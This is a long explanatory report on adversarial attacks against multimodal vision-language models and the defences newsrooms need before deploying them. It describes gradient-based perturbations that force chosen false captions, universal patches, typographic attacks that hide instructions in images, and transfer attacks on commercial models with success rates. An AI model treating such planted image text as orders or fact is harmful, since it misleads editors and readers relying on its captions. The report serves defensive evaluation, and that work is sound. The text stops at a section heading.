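# Adversarial robustness of multimodal models in news media and other critical services: which defences are needed before deployment

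## The models, where they are used, and what an adversarial input is

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Interest in the subject goes back to 2014, when, according to NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, researchers changed pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice and got an image classifier to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". A multimodal model takes images, audio or video together with text and answers in text rather than choosing from a classifier's fixed list of labels, so whoever controls the image can try to make it produce almost any sentence. News organisations have begun to use these models on pictures from strangers, and they, like clinics and carmakers, need to know which defences must be in place before deployment.

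### How an image becomes text

Most current models have three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises. A vision encoder turns an image $I$ into a sequence of vectors $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_N\}$. A projection layer $P$ converts these to $Z = P(X)$, vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model takes $Z$ and the user's text and writes an answer. It receives pieces of images and pieces of words in the same format, as lists of numbers, and researchers call both tokens.

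In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). This gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, with one vector each. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16, and the remaining 256 vectors go through the projection. The language model therefore receives only 256 tokens from an image that started as about 2.4 million numbers, with three colour values per pixel.

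Other designs connect the encoder to the language model differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token and also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. For video, it puts a written timestamp in front of each group of frames. The team started the encoder from the published weights of SigLIP-2 and, in the first stage of training, adjusted only the projection layer. Reusing an encoder sensibly saves work, and it means that a great many models rely on a few public encoders, above all CLIP and the SigLIP family. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a multimodal model may therefore inherit its encoder's weaknesses.

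The answer itself comes out one token at a time. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, write the probability of a text $y$ given images $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where $y_l$ is the $l$-th token and $y_{<l}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The image enters every factor, and so does every word already written. If a disturbed image gets the first few words wrong, the later ones will tend to continue the wrong sentence, fluently. Nothing in the basic pipeline goes back to compare the finished sentence with the photograph.

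### Uses in newsrooms and elsewhere

Whether anyone makes that comparison afterwards depends on the job, and newsrooms have given these systems quite different jobs.

Captions and alt text come closest to the laboratory setting. Alt text is the written description of a picture that screen-reader software speaks aloud for people who cannot see it. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes an AI tool that suggests alt text for approved images inside the newspaper's content management system. The team refined the tool's prompt by scoring its suggestions against a rubric for helpful and accurate descriptions. This scoring finds ordinary mistakes, but it would find an attack only if the attacked picture were in the sample. An editor who compares the photo with the text can still catch a gross error, but a blind reader who relies on the text cannot. The practice is spreading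 beyond news. In *Making research more accessible*, Springer Nature told its journal authors to expect AI-generated alt text for figures from mid-September 2026.

In the archives, nobody looks at most of the output. Reuters has a tool called AVISTA that helps journalists find, tag and edit photos and videos (Gupta, *From lab to newsroom*, 2025). The Associated Press introduced a search across more than 60 million photos that matches a plain-language description to the pictures themselves instead of relying only on their metadata (PetaPixel, *AP Adds AI-Powered Search to its Photo and Video Licensing Platform*, 2023). It has since added AI search to a redesigned library of visual, audio and text content (PetaPixel, *AP Adds AI-Powered Search to Its Vast Content Library*, 2025). For investigative reporting, Zach Seward of The New York Times recommends language models for document and video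 collections that people could never review in full (WAN-IFRA, *Divining data*, 2025). Because people can't check the whole collection, a model's misreading of one file could go unnoticed for years.

Transcription is probably the most settled use. A Reuters representative told the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2024) that the agency's client platform transcribes, translates and shot-lists video and recognises faces in it, with a clear disclaimer that AI did the work. Transcription and translation were also the first tools in the AI Suite that the agency launched in April 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead*. *How Reuters uses AI to speed up discoverability of video news content* reports that AI transcription does worse on poorly shot user-generated video than on studio sound. User-generated video is also the material whose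 origin a newsroom knows least about. The BBC was more cautious with its local radio football commentaries. Journalists checked the AI transcripts before the BBC published them as live text, according to IBC, which organises a yearly broadcasting trade show.

Published accounts of image verification are less detailed. In *What the Financial Times learned from experimenting with AI*, Sam Gould of the consultancy FT Strategies gives the example of a photo from live reporting in which AI instantly translated a street sign. A verification desk might well want such a translation to help establish where a picture was taken, but the example doesn't document a verification workflow. The published accounts of moderation concern text. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) lists The New York Times as a user of Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, for moderating readers'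 comments. A moderation system that also took images would receive some of them from people with a motive to evade it.

AI assistants also summarise the news. NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) reports that the BBC announced a public trial of short "at a glance" summaries in June 2025, which journalists generate with a single approved prompt. The tool takes in and produces only text, so a perturbed photograph cannot enter it. Publishers worry more about assistants run by other companies, on which they cannot install defences. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ole Reissmann, director of AI at Der Spiegel, complains that the magazine now breaks up its journalism and gives the pieces to an AI system outside its control, which reassembles them and attaches the magazine's name.

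For the same article, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. She found that almost every newsroom regards human oversight as its primary safeguard, but that this oversight is under strain. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review because the close reading was tiring them.

Outside news, *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how general-purpose models read photographed blood reports, where a misread value could mislead a patient. NVIDIA gives examples from driving and from web agents, which are programs that operate a browser for a user. In the driving example, the model receives a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question asking whether to stop or go. In the web example, the agent works from screenshots, and the attacker controls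 only a banner advertisement on the screen. In both examples, the system may act on the model's answer before anyone reads it.

### An honest user and somebody else's image

Schlarmann and Hein described the situation that matters most for all these services. An honest user asks an ordinary question and has good reason to trust the model, which is generally reliable on ordinary pictures. A third party, such as a freelancer, a source, an advertiser or an anonymous account, controls only the image. Schlarmann and Hein made an open model write false captions of their choosing for photographs that looked unchanged, and they named news media among the critical platforms where this could do harm.

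In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong output, such as a useless caption or an archive tag under which nobody will find the picture, and tries to lower the probability that the model gives to the correct text. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen output, such as a false claim about a vaccine or an instruction to visit a malicious website, and tries to raise the probability of that text. Targeted attacks are more dangerous for a newsroom because a plausible falsehood is harder to notice than nonsense.

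The change that the attacker makes to the input is the adversarial perturbation, usually written $\delta$. Researchers limit it by a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any single pixel value may change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Researchers write ε as a fraction of the 0 to 255 range that image files use for colour. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 may change to any value between 116 and 124. Schlarmann and Hein used 1/255 and 4/255. Jia and colleagues used 16/255, which can leave a faint texture on smooth areas such as sky. An attack that works at 1/255 is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than one that needs 16/255, but resisting attacks at 1/255 is weaker evidence that a defence works than resisting them at 16/255.

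It may seem odd that a change of a few steps in 255 can matter at all. The explanation lies in the number of pixels. Take any quantity $f$ that the model computes, such as the log-probability of a caption, and let $g_i$ be its sensitivity to the $i$-th pixel value. For small changes

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Random noise mostly cancels out in this sum because its signs are mixed. An attacker who knows the $g_i$ can choose the sign of each $\delta_i$ so that every term pushes in the same direction. The total then reaches $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which has about 2.4 million terms for Gemma 3. The linear formula is a crude approximation of a deep network, but the same intuition applies, since many small changes can have a large combined effect when they all push the same way. This is also why a model can handle an image with ordinary blur or grain and still fail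 when the image has a perturbation that looks milder.

ε does not fit every case. The owner of a banner advertisement can change those pixels as much as they like and no others, so that the limit is one of area and position. NVIDIA notes that simple patches of this kind are brittle when somebody prints them and sticks them on an object, because placement, lighting and camera noise all disturb them. A screenshot has fewer of these problems.

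The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and can calculate the sensitivities directly from them. Anyone has that access if the service runs an open model and they know or guess which one. Against a closed commercial model, attackers usually use a transfer attack. They compute the perturbation on openly available models and then try it on the closed one, hoping that the models share weaknesses. That hope is reasonable because a few public encoders are widely used. Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model. An adaptive attack is designed to overcome a particular defence, and a defence that has faced only attackers unaware of it has not been tested thoroughly.

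### How studies keep score

Clean performance is a model's score on unaltered inputs, and robust performance is its score under a stated attack. The robust score is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. The clean score belongs next to it because a model that gives every picture the same vague caption could be very hard to fool but useless to a newsroom.

Targeted attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal, but each study defines that goal itself. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only if the exact target sentence appeared in the output. Jia and colleagues use a target image instead. They have the model caption both the attacked image and the target image, ask another AI model to rate how similar the captions are, and count a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a success. If the target image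 shows a dog on a beach and the model captions an attacked photo of a parliament "a dog plays by the sea", the attack would succeed by the second rule and probably fail by the first. Rates from the two studies therefore should not be ranked together, even when the percentages are similar.

Researchers usually report caption quality under untargeted attack as a CIDEr score, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions and gives more weight to rare ones. The worst score is 0 and there is no fixed maximum. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, Schlarmann and Hein cited 155.1 as the best result of 2023, while the model they attacked scored 84 on unaltered images. They also shuffled correct captions among the wrong images. These captions scored about 3, so a score near 3 means the caption is unrelated to the image. CIDEr is still a coarse measure for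 journalism, because a caption that is right except for the name of the minister would lose only part of its score.

### Deepfakes, hallucinations and jailbreaks

People confuse three other problems with adversarial inputs. One is deepfakes, which deceive viewers by showing something that never happened. An adversarial image may be a real photograph that shows viewers exactly what took place, so a picture desk can confirm the time, place and photographer without learning how a model will classify or describe the file.

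Even without an attacker, news assistants produce hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in the input. A good sample of ordinary pictures gives an estimate of how often they occur. With an adversarial image, the attacker has chosen the failure in advance, so 99% accuracy on ordinary pictures is very weak evidence of how a model will handle a picture from a hostile source.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to drop its restrictions. The user doesn't need to hide the perturbation because nobody else will see it, and Schlarmann and Hein observed that jailbreak studies allowed much larger changes or set no limit. The defences also differ, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect an editor from a false caption that is polite and well written.

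Defences against adversarial images can be grouped by where they act. In adversarial training, developers train the model on perturbed inputs so that it still answers correctly on them. Input preprocessing alters the image before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. The image can be compressed, have noise added or be purified, which means that a second model reconstructs a clean version. Because some attacks will still get through, monitoring uses detectors, cross-checks or people to look for signs of them in inputs, outputs and patterns of use while the system runs.

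## Attacks tested with full access to the model

To measure how much a defence helps, we need to know how badly the model performs without it. Most of the evidence on undefended models comes from white-box tests, in which researchers attack a model with access to its weights. These tests deliberately favour the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. Testing a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system looks perfect, but an attacker would search for the failure rather than sample at random. If a strong attacker with full access can't find a failure, weaker attackers probably won't either, and one is unlikely to occur by chance.

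A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful version of the image exists within the perturbation limit and that someone with the model's weights can find it. It does not measure how often people will attempt such an attack or how well the same image would work against a closed system.

### How small changes add up

In a simple model, we can calculate by hand how large the combined effect of many small changes can be. Suppose a classifier takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. This gives 150,528 values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

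The attacker may change each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. They raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, so that every change pushes the score up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the signs are random instead, the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015.$$

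The two altered images differ from the original by exactly the same amount at every pixel, yet one moves the score by 5.9, almost 400 times as far as the other. If the score is the log-odds that a picture shows a fire, lowering it by 5.9 takes the classifier from 95% confident to about 5%. The random version typically changes that confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, but the images were almost pure black and white and people could still read them. They also tested whether training on random noise prepares a model for such an attack. A neural network trained on noisy images still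 misclassified 86% or 90% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89% for a network without that training. A test with random noise is easy to run, but it cannot replace a test with an attack.

The linear explanation is wrong in its details for deep networks. Many networks behave exactly like a weighted sum within small regions of the input space. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption behind the original explanation and means that an attacker can't rely on one calculation of the sensitivities, because they change as the image changes.

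### The objective for a caption

Attackers get around this by taking many small steps and recalculating the sensitivities after each one. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} \mathcal{L}(x^{t}))\big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ lists the sensitivity of $\mathcal{L}$ to each pixel value. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to the limit.

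For a classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on one label. A caption is a whole sentence, so Schlarmann and Hein used the loss on the sentence, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the loss on the true caption $y$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x+\delta).$$

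In a targeted attack, they pick a false caption $\hat{y}$ and minimise its loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l} \log p(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l}, x+\delta).$$

Making the true caption improbable is much easier than making the model produce a particular false one, because the attacker can accept any other output. To get the false caption, the attacker has to make each of its words the likely continuation of the words before it.

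### OpenFlamingo in 2023

Schlarmann and Hein tested both attacks on OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters and a CLIP vision encoder. They drew 1,000 images from each of four datasets and ran the attack for 500 steps on each image. In the zero-shot setting, where the model sees only the picture and a short prompt, the CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255, which is below the score of about 3 for captions unrelated to their images. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a dataset of questions about images, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255. Showing the model four example images with correct captions first hardly helped. The COCO score at 1/255 was 11.3 when the attacker altered only the new picture.

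The targeted attack used two sentences, one imitating a phishing message and the other making a health claim that a newsroom would especially want to avoid publishing. The table gives the share of images for which the exact sentence appeared in the output.

| Target caption | Budget ε | No examples | Four examples, only the new image attacked | Four examples, all images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
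| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Schlarmann and Hein attribute the difference between the sentences to length. The vaccination caption has eight words and the password caption four, and a single wrong word counts as a failure. As a rough illustration, an attack that gets each word right with a probability of 90% would get all four words right 66% of the time and all eight 43% of the time. A shorter answer should be easier still, which is consistent with a demonstration by NVIDIA. Its attack on a picture of a red traffic light had to change only one word, from "stop" to "go". After 4 steps the model still favoured "stop"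 by a factor of nearly 4, and after 20 steps it favoured "go" by a factor of more than 3,000. The same method also produced "eject", an answer that designers of such a system probably would not have planned for.

The 4% for the vaccination caption does not show that the model is safe, however. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps because running more on so many images would have taken too much compute. They varied the number of steps on a smaller set of 100 images at 1/255. Untargeted attacks lowered the CIDEr score to 73.9 after one step, 38.6 after ten and 7.5 after 5,000. Targeted attacks never succeeded within ten steps, but succeeded on 12% of images after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. They also found that the vaccination attack became more effective at the small budget with 5,000 steps, which an attacker could easily run on a single photograph.

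CIDEr scores do not show how plausible a wrong caption is. At 1/255, the untargeted attack made the model caption a plane taking off as "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl", and a plate of Japanese food as Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration. At 4/255, the captions were often nonsense, such as "Armadillo is riding armadillo" for a picture of a banana drink. The 4/255 attack is stronger by CIDEr, but an editor would reject the armadillo caption at once, while a fluent caption naming a real person could turn up in archive searches for that person.

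### Newer models and weaker attacks

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, repeated the tests on LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model that also has a CLIP encoder. Without any defence, its COCO score fell from 121.3 to 12.9 at 4/255. Targeted attacks, tested on 25 images with three false captions each and allowed 10,000 steps, succeeded almost 100% of the time. These results confirm the earlier finding on a better captioner, but they provide little evidence about current designs because LLaVA-1.5 also dates from 2023.

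Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four more recent open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Granite Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5 Vision. Their attack needs much less computation because it leaves out the language model. It changes the picture so that the vision encoder's output vectors move away from those of the original, or towards those of another picture the attacker has chosen. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models. For Qwen2.5-VL, the attack took about 100 seconds on one high-end processor, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. If this holds generally, a newsroom that retrains the language half of an open model on its house style but keeps the public encoder still leaves attackers with access to the part they need.

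With a budget of 0.05 (nearly 13/255), the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the caption for at least 93% of images on every model, as judged by another language model. The targeted attack succeeded 41% of the time on Granite Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5. Its targets were demanding because Zini and colleagues paired the pictures at random, so the attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

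Zini and colleagues regard Phi-3.5 as highly robust to targeted attacks. They may be right, but their attack may have been too weak to show it. When they quadrupled the perturbation budget to 0.20, the success rate on Phi-3.5 fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a thorough search should succeed at least as often. The attack ran for only 50 steps, and it may be poorly suited to this model's encoder.

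The results in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) look much more reassuring than the others, but the attack may have been too weak. The paper tested a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on VQA v2, a set of questions about images. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.4% at 2/255 and to 79.0% at 8/255. It still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly at 255/255, a budget at which the attacker could have replaced the picture entirely. Some of those answers were probably guesses that needed no picture, and the scoring was lenient, as it accepted any answer that contained a correct one. The attack also had only 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget. Malik and colleagues used the same dataset and a smaller LLaVA-1.5, and with 100 steps at 8/255 they reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 26.3%. They then reduced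 it to zero with a stronger attack, which tries several correct answers in turn and returns to the images that the model still gets right.

Read alone, the figures from Fox and colleagues suggest a system that loses a few points under attack. A vendor could quote them in good faith, and somebody choosing a model from them could make a serious mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend a simple check of doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. If it does, the search had not finished and the reported robustness is too high. They add that hardly any real attacker could manage 100 steps but not 1,000.

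### Patches and text in the picture

All these attacks change the whole image faintly. An adversarial patch is a small area that the attacker can change by any amount, as in the banner advertisement example.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) shows that an attacker can make a chosen word appear in a caption by altering only a small part of the image. The attack targeted BLIP, an open captioning model from Salesforce that divides each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. It altered only the squares that receive the most attention from the model on average. With 7 of 577 squares altered, about 1.2% of the image, the chosen word appeared in 94% to 96% of cases, depending on the category of word. With five squares the averages were between 78% and 89%, and with three around half.

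More worryingly, the perturbation is universal. Parekh computed it on 20 photographs for each target word, then pasted the same squares, unchanged, into 50 new pictures from another dataset. Schlarmann and Hein, by contrast, had to run hundreds of steps for every new photograph. With a universal patch, the attacker does the computation once and can then mark any number of uploads, which would suit someone who wanted to spoil a whole archive or flood a moderation queue.

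The result is narrower than the headline figure suggests. Parekh tested one model, with full access to it, and did not try the patches on newer models. The targets were single words such as "balloon" or "colonel", along with insults and slurs, and in the published examples the word only had to appear somewhere in the caption. "A person on a motorcycle with a bottle" apparently counted as a success for "bottle". This falls far short of producing a complete false statement about vaccination. The seven squares of noise are also visible to a person looking at the image, although at thumbnail size they could pass for compression damage. When Parekh scattered the change over single pixels to make it look more natural, the attack had to alter 20% to 35% of the image.

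Printed patches are brittle, but defenders cannot rely on this. NVIDIA explains that attackers can make a patch sturdier by randomly moving, rotating and relighting it as they compute it, so that it works on average over many views.

Attacks that use written text are cruder than any of these and don't require access to the model's internals, such as its gradients. Multimodal models can read text in images, which lets a journalist use one to translate a street sign. An attacker can exploit this by putting a false label on an object, or a false place and date in the corner of a photograph, so that the model may rely on the text rather than the rest of the image. Researchers call this a typographic attack and have tested versions of it in medicine and driving. The text can also be an instruction to the model, perhaps in small or pale type that a person would overlook. The attacker needs little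 skill and can try different wordings on the live service until one works.

Robustness to pixel changes within a fixed budget offers no assurance against attacks that place words in the picture. The model has not misread the image in the ordinary sense, because the words are there. A newsroom can't blank out all lettering, since it often wants the model to read a placard or shop sign. It needs a model that reports the words as words, without treating them as facts about the scene or as orders.

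## Attacks tested on commercial models from outside

An attacker who sends a picture to a newsroom that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini does not have the model's weights, so they have to rely on a transfer attack computed on CLIP or other open encoders. Several older transfer attacks almost always fail on current commercial models. Attacks published in 2026 often succeed more than half the time, under the researchers' loose definition of success.

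### Why an attack can carry over

Different encoders learn similar features because they are trained on large collections of photographs and have to draw many of the same distinctions, such as between a crowd and an empty field. Two encoders can therefore react in partly similar ways to the same change in an image, even if they have different designs and share no weights.

The simple classifier with 150,528 pixel values shows how little similarity is enough. Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation on it and sends the image to a second, hidden classifier, whose weights are also either 0.01 or −0.01. The signs of the two sets of weights agree for 55% of the pixel values, barely more than chance. With a budget of 1/255, the perturbation moved the first classifier's score by 5.9. It moves the hidden one by

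$$(0.55 - 0.45) \times 5.9 \approx 0.59.$$

This is a tenth of the original effect, but almost 40 times the typical effect of random noise. With a budget of 16/255, the hidden score would move by 9.4, more than the attacker could move the first classifier's score with full access and a budget of 1/255. Real encoders are not linear, but the example suggests why transfer attacks can work and why they need larger budgets.

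In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied how much a targeted attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could change each pixel. The average success rate was 4% at a limit of 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. For attackers with full access to OpenFlamingo, a limit of 4/255 was enough to make it write a chosen sentence for most images.

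Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared encoders directly. They gave 1,000 captioned photographs to two CLIP models and to two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and checked whether the encoders treated the same pictures as alike. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

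where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two encoders' feature vectors, with one row per picture and the average subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of features have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale. The researchers found similarity between CLIP and the other models across several late layers, and in some cases it was higher there than at the final layer.

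The result for LLaVA-1.6 is not very surprising, since its predecessor uses a CLIP encoder, so InternVL is a better test. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the main evidence that they share features with open encoders is that the attacks work on them.

However, the similarity is only partial. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows the attention maps of ten encoders for one image, and they concentrate on noticeably different regions. A perturbation can therefore exploit peculiarities of one encoder that the commercial model doesn't share. When Yuan and colleagues computed their attack on a single CLIP encoder, it succeeded on 6% of images for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. With three encoders, the rates were 45%, 77% and 51%, since a perturbation that misleads three encoders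 at once is more likely to mislead another one.

More computation doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful. Jia and colleagues found that success on commercial models stopped rising after a certain point and then fell slightly. If the attacker knew the target model's weights, a longer search should keep improving the attack. But here the search optimises the image against open encoders, and those improvements may not carry over to the commercial model.

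### The tests of 2026

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five then-recent commercial models. They randomly paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target images from COCO and altered each photograph, within a budget of 16/255, so that open encoders would treat it like its target. An attack again counted as successful if GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the similarity between the tested model's descriptions of the two images at 0.5 or higher. They also ran two other attacks from 2026, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, on the same pairs.

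| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of sampling error is about ±3 percentage points. When Jia and colleagues ran two older attacks on six slightly earlier commercial models, both attacks reached the 0.5 threshold for less than 1% of pairs. Descriptions of unrelated pictures evidently almost never score that high by chance, so coincidence explains very little of the success.

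On the six earlier models, the new attack succeeded for 85.5% of pairs in a set of 100 but for 75.0% in the full set of 1,000. The researchers had used 100 pairs per model to choose the attack's settings, so the smaller test probably overstates its success rate, although those pairs may also have been easier. The published tuning runs did not include the five August models, so the results on those models are a cleaner test. Six kinds of input preprocessing weakened the attack, but it remained effective.

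Newer versions were not always harder to attack. The attack success rate was 69.6% on GPT-5.5 and lower on all three GPT-5.6 models, and it fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5. But it rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lower rates may reflect a deliberate defence, a different encoder or a change in how the service resizes images, and an outside test can't distinguish between these.

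Nie and colleagues got similar results with another attack, computed on three CLIP models. With the same budget and nearly the same success rule, its success rate averaged 77.1% on ten leading commercial models. The lowest rate among all 24 models they tested was 49.2%. At 8/255, half the usual budget, the attack's success rate still averaged 47.7% on six models.

They also tested whether the attack works when the user asks a specific question, as a journalist might. They used 300 images from VQA v2 with their questions, and did not tailor the perturbations to the questions. The average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. For a newsroom, this is more worrying than another captioning score, because the attacker doesn't need to predict what the user will ask.

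Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably prevent attacks. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, switching on extended reasoning changed the attack success rate by less than 3 percentage points on each of three models. The attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 64% with none. The model reasons from the encoder's output, so if the encoder represents a street as a kitchen, the model will reason about a kitchen.

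Providers also have little chance of noticing these attacks in advance, because an attacker can finish the image without querying the commercial model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared this approach with a version that first sent the target model 121 queries per image, and the queries added only 4 to 6 percentage points. A limit on suspicious queries might stop the second version, but it would not stop the first, which is almost as effective. The attacks also need little computing power. Nie and colleagues measured about 79 seconds per image for MPCAttack and 283 seconds for M-Attack-V2 on one consumer graphics card.

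A second company's model would not reliably catch the mistake. The August test used the same pairs for every model, so the models' individual failure rates give a lower limit on how often they failed together. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 61.4% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 on 75.6%, so both failed on at least 37%. Sol, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all failed on at least 18%. The true overlap is probably larger, because the attack exploits features that the models share. When models fail together, their descriptions would also tend to agree, and an editor could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

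### What counts as success

GPT-4o scores the two descriptions under instructions to ignore fine details and concentrate on whether they have the same main subject. Scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean only a related theme, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 1.0 means nearly the same meaning. An attack can therefore meet the 0.5 threshold for success without reproducing the target's details, let alone an exact false sentence.

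Yuan and colleagues reported their results at four thresholds, so we can see how much the success rate depends on this choice.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
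| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

With extended reasoning on, the rates at 0.9 ranged from 3.3% to 15.0%. The same altered images could therefore be used to claim that the attack on GPT-5.4 works three times in four or about once in 26.

The 0.9 column probably understates the attacker's control. A model that describes the same unaltered picture twice will choose different details, so even a perfect attack might often score below 0.9. As a second check, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns from the description of each target image, then looked for them in the description of the altered photograph. On GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, at least one keyword appeared in 73% to 92% of cases, but all the keywords appeared in only 20% to 28%.

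These attacks can therefore often replace the subject of a description, but they rarely control the details. The appropriate threshold depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to hide a photograph of a protest in an archive only needs the model to describe something else. Even the 0.3 column may undercount successes of this kind, because it includes only descriptions that resemble one chosen target. Making a caption accuse a particular minister of a particular act requires almost every word to be right. These success rates don't measure how often that would work, but it would probably be much harder, judging by the 0.9 column.

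### Image moderation

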